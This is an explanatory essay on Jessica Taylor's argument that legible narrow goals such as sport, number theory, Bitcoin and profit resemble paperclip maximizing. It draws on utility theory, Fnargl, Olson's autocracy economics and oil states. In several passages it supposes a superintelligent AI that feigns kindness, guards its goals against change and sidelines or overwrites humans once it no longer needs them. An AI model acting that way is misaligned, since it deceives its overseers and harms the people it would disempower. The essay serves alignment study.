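# Jessica Taylor's "Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal"

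## The essay and the ideas it starts from

*Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* (2023) is an essay by Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Taylor published it on 10 October 2023 on the blog Unstable Ontology and on LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. The essay starts from the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips, usually given as an example of a bizarre mind. Taylor thinks many people and institutions resemble it, because they often organise themselves around goals with little connection to human welfare, such as finishing a video game in record time or proving theorems in number theory. Taylor attributes the popularity of these goals to a shared standard for measuring progress and to the good that pursuing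 them tends to do people along the way. But pursuing such goals is safe only while the optimizer needs human help, and a superintelligent AI would not need it.

Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe advanced AI. There Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) presents as an alternative to agents that maximize. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10 percent of the actions a person might take, instead of searching for the single best action. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight areas of research on keeping learning systems aligned with their operators' interests.

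### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. An early published version appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In it, well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine ends up wanting paperclips and turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It is unclear who thought of the idea first. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, with an early mention on a mailing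 list, while *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an older text of the same entry, credits Bostrom.

The paperclip maximizer story was meant to show that great intelligence does not bring human values with it. The machine kills people without malice, by using up resources they need to live. According to LessWrong, paperclips made a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Many readers took the story as a warning that people might give an AI the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that he had a different failure in mind, in which people try to give an AI one goal but its internal processes produce another that looks arbitrary to them.

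Both versions concern a superintelligence, and Bostrom did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and perform much worse than one person in many fields. Taylor looks for paperclip maximizers among groups of this sort.

### Utility functions and the money pump

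Taylor models the paperclip maximizer as an agent whose utility function is proportional to the number of paperclips in the universe. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can weigh risky options by their expected score. To find the expected score of an option, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

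EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X, and u(o) is its utility. Suppose that each paperclip has a utility of 1. A plan that is certain to yield 1,000 paperclips scores 1,000. A plan with a 10 percent chance of 20,000 paperclips, and otherwise none, scores 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000, so the maximizer chooses the second plan. Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter, so the maximizer would make the same choices if each paperclip had a utility of 2.

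The usual argument for expecting capable agents to behave this way is that agents with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by their own standards. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to such an agent, that leaves it poorer with nothing gained. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay 1 dollar for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 dollars.

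| Swap | Why the agent accepts | It now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C | $9 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B | $8 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A | $7 |

The agent is back where it began and 3 dollars poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so a second round will cost it another 3 dollars. No utility function could produce these choices, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

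*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, whose example concerned academic posts that trade salary against rank. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the pump. It sees that the second swap will lead to the third and so back to A, and because it prefers C to A, it makes the first swap and stops. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump and rearranges the offers. The agent holds A and may pay a dollar at the outset to keep it and end the trading. If it declines, it may take B instead and stop there. If it declines that too, it may swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would take C at the last step, so at the step before it would take B, which it prefers to C. Its choice at the outset is therefore between A less a dollar and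 B. If it prefers A to B by more than a dollar's worth, it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

An agent can fit the theory without having any numbers in mind. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of a hospital administrator with 100 million dollars who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator succeeds, then (leaving aside projects too large for the budget) an observer can describe the spending by a single price per life. For instance, the administrator might fund every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and none that costs more. If no single price fits, the same money could have saved more lives. The description holds even though the administrator may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant. This matters for Taylor's argument because a sports league or a company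 has no single mind that could hold a utility function. The general inference from avoiding such losses to maximizing expected utility remains contested, for example in *There are no coherence theorems*.

### Two forms of the orthogonality thesis

Consistency limits very little what an agent may want. An agent can't consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it can rank the three from best to worst in any of the six possible orders, and ranking worlds by how many paperclips they contain is as consistent as any other ranking. The orthogonality thesis extends the point to intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis leaves open whether a goal is morally reasonable.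 He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Taylor takes the thesis from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page by Yudkowsky that separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, one that an agent can feasibly work out how to achieve, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". Like Bostrom's thesis, this is a claim about what can exist. The strong form adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal", meaning that it need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and is no harder to build or run than the difficulty of making paperclips requires. Bostrom does not make the stronger claim, and he notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give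 a superintelligence a chosen goal.

Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food in the meantime. He argues on Arbital that an agent that simply wants paperclips could plan at least as well as people who want the money. The strong form would be false if the agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and if that blind spot made it less capable than the paid workers. The claim doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

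Yudkowsky argues that even a very clever machine would not replace a silly goal with a better one, because it would judge the change by the goal it has now. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to start caring about human welfare, because fewer paperclips would result. Taylor quotes both forms of the thesis in the 2023 essay without disputing either, but had come to reject the strong form by 2024.

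### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, so their behavior may differ less than their goals do. Bostrom describes five of these means. For example, a machine that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to calculate digits of pi both have reason to stay in existence, so that they can keep working on their goals. Both also have reason to protect those goals from alteration, because a future version with other aims would stop working on them. Both would gain from better reasoning and more information, from better technology, and from more matter and energy. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if doing so had no downside.

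As a result, an agent's behaviour reveals little about what it ultimately wants much of the time. According to Arbital, a paperclip maximizer needs no curiosity to be a good scientist, because it can see that research now means more paperclips later. It could pretend to be kind for the same reason. Its laboratories and power stations might look just like those a friendlier agent would build.

Bostrom limits the idea in two ways. We can know what means an agent will want without knowing what plan it will follow, and an agent among rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by expanding. Taylor applies the idea to goals that depend on what happens in the distant future. Whether such an agent wants paperclips, low entropy or as much positive conscious experience as possible, it has a reason in the short term to gain influence over that future for agents who share its values.

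### The two opening questions and the argument

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Taylor opens by asking which are likely, and divides this into two questions: why utility-maximizing agents would control the future, and what sorts of utility functions are likely to arise.

On the question about control, Taylor argues that a long-term plan can succeed only if the agent makes tradeoffs, for instance between a safe gain now and a larger, uncertain one later. Utility theory is the theory of making tradeoffs under uncertainty, so Taylor concludes that it probably describes the agents that will shape the far future.

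Taylor considers which utility functions will arise, starting with biological organisms, which already behave approximately like utility maximizers. They model the world, want things in it, and to some degree resist wireheading, in which an agent triggers its own reward signal and neglects the world outside. But they seldom want inclusive fitness, meaning an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Taylor argues that for a goal to become common, processes such as genetic mutation must be fairly likely to produce it, and pursuing it must help an organism leave more organisms with similar goals. Hunger easily meets both conditions. A desire for inclusive fitness would surely help an organism reproduce, but mutation may be so unlikely to produce it that rough substitutes are far more common.

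This explains hunger better than it explains goals like winning at chess, which correlate poorly with inclusive fitness. People put great effort into such goals, and leagues, university departments and companies reward them for it. Most of the essay tries to explain why, and its whole argument is as follows.

1. Great influence over the future requires consistent tradeoffs, so the agents that have it will behave approximately like utility maximizers.
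2. Such agents seek similar means almost whatever their final goals are.
3. Among organisms, the common goals are those that arise easily and help their holders to multiply. They need not be inclusive fitness itself.
4. Human societies also contain popular goals with little direct connection to inclusive fitness or to human values. Taylor's examples include sport, mathematics and Bitcoin, and the essay calls goals of this kind MacGuffins.
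5. These goals attract people because they are legible, which means that outsiders can measure success by one shared standard. A legible goal helps a large group to coordinate and to decide consistently, and this makes the group more powerful.
6. Pursuing a legible goal takes skills, machinery and wealth that people also want for other reasons, so they benefit from the pursuit. Taylor's main illustration is Fnargl, an imaginary alien dictator who wants only gold and does best by taxing a prosperous human economy.
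7. The benefit lasts only while the optimizer depends on people. A superintelligent AI could pursue its goal without them, and it would have reason to limit their power so that they did not compete with it for resources.
8. A superintelligent AI therefore needs goals that match human values directly, and the match has to be closer than the one between human values and inclusive fitness.

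## Sport, mathematics, Bitcoin and companies as narrow optimizers

Evolution keeps desires such as hunger fairly close to inclusive fitness, but nothing comparable constrains the goals that social systems reward. A chess federation is not harmed if its champions have no children, because it can recruit other people's children. Taylor finds it striking that a widely shared goal can be so far from human values.

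Taylor sorts the examples loosely by how much they resemble paperclip making. Bitcoin mining, sport, games and number theory resemble it most. Companies come next. What is profitable can differ from what is good for people, but lawmakers designed the rules of business partly with human values in mind. Law and religion resemble it least. Courts decide which behaviour counts as antisocial, and their precedents record how they weighed competing considerations. Religions encourage their followers to have children, follow rules in dealing with each other and spread the faith, so religious goals also tend to reproduce themselves.

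| Activity | Goal | Shared standard | By-product, according to Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Solve a cryptographic puzzle | Whether the answer meets a published target | Computing machinery |
| Sport | Win | Scores and times | Weight training, mental discipline |
| Chess and other board games | Win | The rules of the game | Search algorithms, AlphaGo |
| Gambling | Win money | The payout | Bayesian probability theory |
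| Speedrunning | Finish a video game quickly | Completion time | Close analysis of games |
| Number theory | Prove theorems about whole numbers | A valid proof | Gödel's results, RSA encryption |
| Companies | Make a profit | Money | Useful goods at low cost |

### How the by-products arise

To play chess well, a program has to look ahead and account for an opponent with the opposite aim. The minimax algorithm does this by scoring each move according to the reply that would be worst for the program. Suppose the possible replies to move A leave the program's position worth +5 or −3, and the replies to move B leave it worth +1 or 0. The program plays B, because its worst result is then 0 instead of −3. The same calculation works in any contest between two sides with opposed interests.

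Taylor has an even clearer case in number theory. RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, lets anyone encrypt a message with a public pair of numbers, but only the holder of a secret number can decrypt it. With the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33, the public pair can be 33 and 3, and the secret number is then 7. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Finding the 7 requires the two primes, and real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, so an eavesdropper who knows only their product cannot feasibly recover them. Leonhard Euler proved the theorem that RSA relies on in the eighteenth century, without any such use in mind.

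The gambling example is less precise. Probability theory grew out of games of chance, notably in the letters Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. But Taylor credits gambling with Bayesian probability in particular, the branch concerned with revising beliefs on new evidence. Its founders worked about a century later and were also interested in other questions.

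Taylor's examples are all successes. She does not count the theorems and chess openings that never helped anyone outside the field, or ask what the same people would have produced by working on search or encryption directly. The examples support the modest claim that people who pursue a nearly arbitrary goal can produce useful things along the way, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Why legible goals spread

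Taylor argues that people take up these goals because they are legible, which lets a large group make consistent tradeoffs without much discussion. By-products can't be the reason, since nobody in 1900 played chess for the sake of search algorithms. Suppose a delivery company has two depots. One spends 80 dollars for each hour of delay it prevents, and the other refuses to spend 20 dollars to prevent an hour. If the first depot prevents one hour less and the second one hour more, customers wait no longer in total and the company saves 60 dollars. Managers may never notice this if they talk only of "good service", but they can find the saving without meeting if they must put a price on an hour of delay. Taylor compares inconsistent decisions in companies to the preferences that expose an agent to a money pump.

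A common measure also lets strangers judge each other. Two speedrunners on different continents can compare times without agreeing on why the game is worth playing. People who share a goal find like-minded people and practice working together. Taylor sees a similar effect in altruism. Two selfish people with identical characters still want different things, because each wants the benefit for themselves, while two altruists can want the same outcome. Taylor's example is friendships formed through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

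In Taylor's account, legible goals spread because the groups that adopt them get more done. This is plausible, but Taylor doesn't compare these groups with ones that lack such goals. For the explanation to work, the individuals deciding whether to join must also share in the group's advantage. Legible goals could make this possible through prizes, salaries and reputation. For example, a sponsor can reward the fastest runner only if people agree on who is fastest.

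Taylor calls these goals MacGuffins, a film-makers' word for an object that matters in a story mainly because everyone chases it. Taylor takes the word from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who used it in a review of *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In that book, Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that hidden motives, such as the wish for status and allies, drive much of what people do in medicine, education, charity and politics. Hanson usually argues that people would behave differently if they went to the doctor only for their health, so they must want something else.

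Mowshowitz accepts that people have other motives, but thinks they have them "in addition to" the stated one. Anyone who seeks status in medicine has to make a plausible case that they care about health, because rivals gain by exposing those who don't. One good way to do that is to improve somebody's health, so some people get healthier even if most of the effort goes into rivalry. Mowshowitz thinks it would be a bad mistake to drop the pretence and compete openly for status.

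Taylor stretches this idea, which Mowshowitz applied to goals that matter. He says that if the MacGuffin were unimportant, the contestants would leave and compete somewhere else. Speedrunning suggests that this is too strict, because speedrunners keep competing for record times that have no importance outside their group. Perhaps it is enough that the group treats the goal as important.

### Whether the examples are maximizers

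A commenter on Taylor's essay found the comparison with speedrunning confusing, because many people speedrun for fun and making paperclips isn't fun. The commenter thought society probably wants lots of niche ways to have fun, even if it doesn't want absurd numbers of paperclips. The comparison is open to the same doubt when people compete for pay or status. A footballer may want to win mainly because winners earn more, whereas a true paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips.

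Taylor can reply that participants' motives don't determine what the group optimizes. The hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's example hates the idea of putting a price on a life but still spends according to a single one. A speedrunning leaderboard orders runs by time, whether the runners compete for fun or sponsorship. This answers part of the objection, but sports leagues also ban drugs that would make athletes faster, and runners quit when they get bored, which a speed maximizer would not do. These groups optimize hard within limits that people set for other reasons. By the end of the essay, Taylor herself writes "paperclip-maximizer-like", and the resemblance is close enough to support the argument about coordination.

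Two science fiction writers had made nearly the opposite complaint in 2017, that companies are already maximizers and do harm as a result. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, took up Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He thinks the technologists who fear such a machine have imagined "a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017). He grants that the people who run companies are capable of reflection, but argues that capitalism does not reward them for it. Stross (2017) made a similar comparison in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. According to Boing Boing's (2017) summary, he sees corporations as "slow AIs", which optimize for one kind of growth above any moral consideration.

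Taylor accepts the comparison but thinks the rule of law generally steers companies towards making things people value. That works only as long as companies take the law as given, and another commenter under the essay objected that lobbying and corruption help them bend it. The objection follows from Taylor's own premises. Suppose a safety rule will cost a company 10 million dollars, and a 2 million dollar campaign has a 30 percent chance of removing it. The expected saving is 0.3 × 10 million = 3 million dollars, which is more than the campaign costs, so a company that maximizes profit will pay for it even if the rule benefits the public. Stross made a related point about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

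The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agreed that capitalism optimizes relentlessly for money and added that politics does the same for electability. If so, the people who regulate companies are also competing on a narrow measure, and a company's money may help them win. Taylor can grant all of this, since the essay says outright that profit diverges from human values. The remaining dispute is over how large the harm is compared with the benefit of the goods, which neither Taylor nor the two science fiction writers try to measure.

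The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries more about what narrow goals do to the people who adopt them. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with rich or still-developing values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Value capture happens when the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone takes up exercise for health and enjoyment, buys a step counter and ends up chasing steps. Law school applicants ask which school ranks highest, when they might have asked which one suited the kind of lawyer they hoped to become.

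Nguyen and Taylor describe the same property of metrics. A number is easy to share between people with little common background, because it leaves out whatever only an insider could judge. For Taylor, this makes coordination easy. Nguyen stresses what the number leaves out, and what people lose when they adopt an institution's ready-made values instead of working out values that fit their own lives.

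Nguyen is much less critical of games. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) he argues that players can take up a goal for the sake of the struggle and drop it when the game ends. Mowshowitz, a former professional game player, similarly says that an athlete who won without a real contest would feel that the win did not count. So on Nguyen's account speedrunning is fairly harmless, although it is among Taylor's most paperclip-like examples. Grades and step counts are more worrying because they are closely related to something people care about and can be mistaken for it.

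Taylor could respond by agreeing with Mowshowitz that people keep other motives alongside the measured one. The extent probably varies, since a hobbyist can ignore a leaderboard more easily than a scientist can ignore citation counts. Value capture is a more serious problem for the claim about by-products. Taylor counts cheap goods and encryption as benefits because people want them for independent reasons. If chasing a metric also changes what people want, their satisfaction with the results is weaker evidence that chasing it benefited them.

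### Bitcoin mining and AI data centres

Bitcoin can be used to check one of the claimed by-products. The network records payments in blocks, and companies known as miners compete to add the next block. A miner's computer assembles a block, includes an arbitrary number and runs the block through a fixed formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target, the miner earns new bitcoin and fees. If not, the computer changes the number and tries again. The software resets the target about every two weeks to keep the pace near one block every ten minutes, so a miner who adds machines gets a larger share of the rewards but raises the total only temporarily. This work makes the record of payments expensive to falsify, a benefit paperclips would not provide, but the answers have no other use.

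Taylor argues that mining still does some wider good, because it pays for computing machinery that people can turn to other tasks. This is mostly wrong about the machines, because Bitcoin miners use chips that are built to run that one formula very fast and can do little else. In late 2023 Ben Gagnon, chief mining officer of the Canadian miner Bitfarms, concluded that the company's most valuable asset was its electricity supply. Tully (2026) reports in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* that Gagnon wanted to demolish the mines, sell the chips and supply the power to new plants on the same sites. He became chief executive in 2024. Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that the company would leave mining over two years. It renamed itself Keel Infrastructure in April 2026.

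The sites and power contracts proved reusable on a large scale. Core Scientific (2025), another large miner, reported that mining brought in about 66 million of its 81 million dollars of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. By the following summer, Core Scientific (2026) had leased about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity to data-centre customers, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and put the potential revenue at more than 24 billion dollars. It has since said that it earns most of its revenue from housing customers' computers, largely for AI, and is converting its remaining mines. The Australian company Iren moved even faster. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* (2026) reports that from July to September 2026 Iren earned 200 million dollars from AI computing, up from 71 million the previous quarter, and 28 million from Bitcoin, down from 67 million.

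These companies may be ahead of the rest. Ansari (2026), writing for S&P Global in February, described miners' AI revenue so far as modest. In April, Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported that the companies were forecast to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year.

Taylor's claim therefore holds up better for the resources behind the machinery than for the machinery itself. Instrumental convergence predicts this, since electricity is useful for almost any goal and a chip built for one formula is not. The mining companies switched when the price of bitcoin fell and AI firms offered a better return, which suggests that bitcoin had always been a means of making money for them.

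It is harder to say how much of the benefit is due to Bitcoin. Tully notes that Bitfarms and other miners came to Quebec because it already had plentiful, fairly cheap hydroelectric power. Some of the electricity that miners now sell to AI firms might have been available to those firms anyway, and the revenue figures cannot show how much.

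## Why a narrow goal can serve people, and when it stops doing so

AI firms got power supplies and buildings from Bitcoin mining, although nobody had mined Bitcoin to help them. Taylor doesn't think such benefits are luck, because almost any goal, pursued on a large enough scale, requires a productive economy, which people also want. As an extreme example, Taylor borrows a story about a ruler who does not care about people at all.

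### Fnargl's gold

Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, told the story of Fnargl in 2007 on his blog Unqualified Reservations, where he argued for replacing democracy with a state run like a company. He was looking for the worst result a rational dictator could produce. Fnargl is an alien who comes to Earth for gold and will leave after a thousand years with as much of it as possible. No human weapon can hurt him, and he can kill anyone, anywhere, by snapping his fingers. He has no other powers and can't walk, so somebody has to carry him around. But the power to kill is enough to make him head of a world government.

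If Fnargl sent everyone to the gold mines, they would soon starve, so he has to let some of them farm. Miners dig up more gold with shovels than with bare hands, and far more with mechanical diggers, so he also needs factories, steel, fuel and people who can repair engines. Each of these brings in more gold than another gang of slaves would. Once he has allowed for all of them, he is running something close to an ordinary economy, and the simplest way to get gold out of it is to let people trade and then tax them.

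Fnargl sets up courts for the same reason. Two farmers who fight over a field grow less food, so he gains from a legal system that settles such disputes fairly and quickly. He announces tax rates in advance because few people will build a workshop that he might seize next year. He follows a fair procedure before he kills anyone because people work badly when they fear dropping dead at any moment. Newspapers can print what they like about him because they can't hurt him.

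Moldbug concluded that "anything that makes Fnargl richer has to make us richer, and vice versa." Taylor calls this speculative and makes a weaker claim. She thinks Fnargl would build the sort of infrastructure that rational people would build for themselves, but that he and his subjects would also compete for power, which makes their interests less aligned. She adds that a civilisation could surely do better, by any measure of success, than it would by chasing gold.

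The Congo Free State is a counterexample even to the weaker claim. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned it from 1885 to 1908 and wanted revenue from it, much of which came from wild rubber. His agents set quotas for villages and enforced them with hostage-taking, mutilation and killing. *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), Scott Alexander's critique of Moldbug and his allies, puts the deaths at 8 million, though estimates vary widely. Villagers could collect rubber from wild vines with simple tools, and an official could check their work by weighing it. Leopold needed their labour, but he didn't need them to repair engines or invest in workshops. Fnargl's mildness seems to depend on needing people's skill and willing effort, not just their labour.

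### How much a selfish ruler takes

Economists have made a similar argument about human rulers. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares bandits who rob a place and move on with a bandit who settles there. People have little reason to produce anything when roving bandits take whatever they find. A settled bandit collects more in the long run if he keeps other thieves out and takes only part of each harvest. Olson thinks most governments of large populations began this way. His example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

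McGuire and Olson (1996) modeled this formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. In their model, a ruler who taxes a territory has an "encompassing" stake in it because he receives a share of whatever it produces. The stake limits how much he takes and gives him a reason to pay for public goods such as roads and policing.

A small made-up example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of gold a year between them if nobody taxes them, and work less as the tax rate t rises, so that their output is 100(1 − t). The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times the output:

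R(t) = 100t(1 − t)

The slope of this curve is 100(1 − 2t), which is zero when t is one half, so revenue peaks there at 25.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for the ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moldbug is right only when the tax rate is above one half, where a tax cut benefits both the ruler and his subjects. Below one half, the ruler can gain by raising the rate, but his subjects lose. For example, if he raises it from 25 to 50 percent, he gains 6.25 and they lose 31.25.

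The ruler also builds too little. Suppose a road would raise output by 10 percent, from 50 to 55. The ruler receives half of the extra 5, so he will build the road only if it costs less than 2.5. If it costs 4, he won't build it, even though society as a whole would gain. Olson's general rule is that an autocrat stops spending on public goods when the last dollar spent raises national income by the reciprocal of his share, which is two dollars if his share is one half.

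Fnargl may do worse than this ruler because he can't see what people produce. Taylor points out that he relies on information from people who have reasons to deceive him. A mine owner who digs up 100 kilograms can report 60. Taylor treats this as an aside, since the story could be changed to give Fnargl extensive surveillance. But that change would make his subjects worse off, because his ignorance is part of what protects them. If he knew that each of the ten could produce 10 units, he could demand 8 from each on pain of death, however much they earned. Extra work would then bring no extra tax, so they would work at full capacity. Fnargl would collect 80 instead of 25, and each person would keep 2 instead of 2.5 while working twice as hard.

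They are safer if they are the rulers. Suppose six of the ten people control the government, earn 60 of the 100 units and share any tax revenue among themselves. With a 10 percent tax, they would collect 9 and keep 48.6 of their own earnings. That total of 57.6 is less than the 60 they have with no tax, so they hold back because they earn their living in the economy they would be taxing. McGuire and Olson prove the general result that a majority with a large enough share of market income will not redistribute anything to itself.

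Fnargl's incentive to treat people well also depends on his staying for a thousand years. Olson argues that a ruler who expects to fall soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it will yield before he falls. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last thirty years can collect 150 from it, ignoring interest, so he leaves it alone. One who expects to last ten years would collect only 50, so he takes the mill. He may promise not to, but no court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise. Moldbug concedes that Fnargl's good behaviour would weaken towards the end of his stay.

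Moldbug knew that actual dictators were much worse than Fnargl, and in passages collected in Alexander's *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), he blamed this on their insecurity. He wrote that Stalin and Mao used terror because they assumed that everyone wanted to kill them and take their jobs. He proposed making the ruler secure by fitting every government weapon with a cryptographic lock, so that rebel soldiers' guns would not fire. The ruler would then no longer need his army's goodwill. Moldbug thought that depending on other people made rulers govern badly, whereas Taylor argues that such dependence keeps a narrow optimizer safe.

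### When people cost more than they yield

In the example, each person produces 5 units a year and pays the ruler 2.5. While he has no other source of gold, he loses 2.5 units a year by driving anyone away. Now suppose he acquires machines that earn him 3 units a year after costs, using the land and energy that support one person. He gains half a unit by replacing that person, even though total output falls, because he never received the 2.5 units the person kept. A selfish ruler may therefore replace people with machines well before the machines are as productive as the people.

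A ruler who has no use for people does not necessarily get rid of them. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. They could leave other bands alone. The machines change this because they give the ruler another use for the resources people live on.

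Taylor expects a superintelligent AI to be in this position, and thinks worries about job automation are partly about the same problem on a smaller scale. Companies that chase profit have needed workers, and they may stop serving human welfare as that need goes away.

A comment on the essay explains why the danger would be easy to miss. Agents with very different values want similar means, so a society can contain a great deal of misalignment that nobody notices. Most people in a city can ignore how their neighbours' values differ from their own. The differences become a glaring problem only when one party is strong enough to coerce the others or, beyond that, to "overwrite" them. The commenter observes that Fnargl coerces people but never overwrites them. If this is right, centuries of tolerable life under selfish rulers and companies are weak evidence about a much stronger agent, because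 the strong still needed the weak then. The commenter thinks a human given such power might well spare everyone else, though relying on that would be a poor plan, and expects an unrestrained superintelligent Fnargl to leave no survivors.

Moldbug ran into the same difficulty in his own scheme. In the post *The Dire Problem and the Virtual Option*, he imagines a king who runs California for profit and finds that millions of his subjects are "financial liabilities", so killing them would raise the value of the state. Moldbug saw that this group would grow as technology advanced, until it might include most people. He offers several safeguards. The king will have promised to protect his subjects, will want to keep his reputation, and will regard himself as answerable to God. He can create work by distorting the market, for instance by paving roads with brick, which men with few skills can lay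 well. People who still can't support themselves may become wards of a charity, a company or a private patron, or they may choose to live in sealed pods and spend their days in a virtual world.

Alexander replies in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* that a government that makes the law can pass a law allowing it to shoot people. A promise would bind the king only if he needed his subjects' consent, and the scheme was designed so that he wouldn't. If they had the power to extract a promise, they would ask him to govern for their benefit and not merely to refrain from killing them. Alexander also doubts that a ruler who maximizes profit would damage his own economy to give people dignified work. This seems right, and the same objection applies to Moldbug's wardships and pods. Like make-work, they require a king who wants something besides revenue, which is why Moldbug had to give Fnargl a conscience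 once some of the subjects stopped producing revenue.

### Governments that live on oil

So far every government has needed people, but some have not needed much tax revenue from them. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but agricultural exports did not.

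Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, which weakens people's demand for a say in how they spend the money. They can also pay for larger security forces. And an economy built on oil may draw fewer people into education and work that tend to produce democratic movements. The tax explanation is close to Taylor's point about dependence, but the security explanation is different, since a ruler who relied heavily on taxpayers could also use a windfall to hire more police.

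Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought it was a mistake to compare oil states with other states, because they differ in many ways that predate the oil. A weak government with few other industries may also come to rely on oil because it is weak. Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether individual countries became less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

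Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and argued that oil's effect depends on the period. They agreed that oil wealth may have had no effect before the 1970s, but found that from about 1980 it made dictatorships markedly less likely to become democracies. They argued that foreign companies used to take most of the profits, and that governments in developing countries captured them only after the upheavals of the 1970s. This fits the idea of dependence well, because oil should free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only once the money reaches him. But Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and world politics also changed in other ways during those years.

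The oil states are better evidence about political power than about welfare. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free schooling and health care and don't tax their wages, while Equatorial Guinea has had large oil revenues and widespread poverty. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. All these governments still need soldiers, officials and engineers, so none is as independent as Taylor's superintelligence would be. I would be surprised if losing that dependence made rulers more responsive, but we can't estimate from the studies how much worse things would get.

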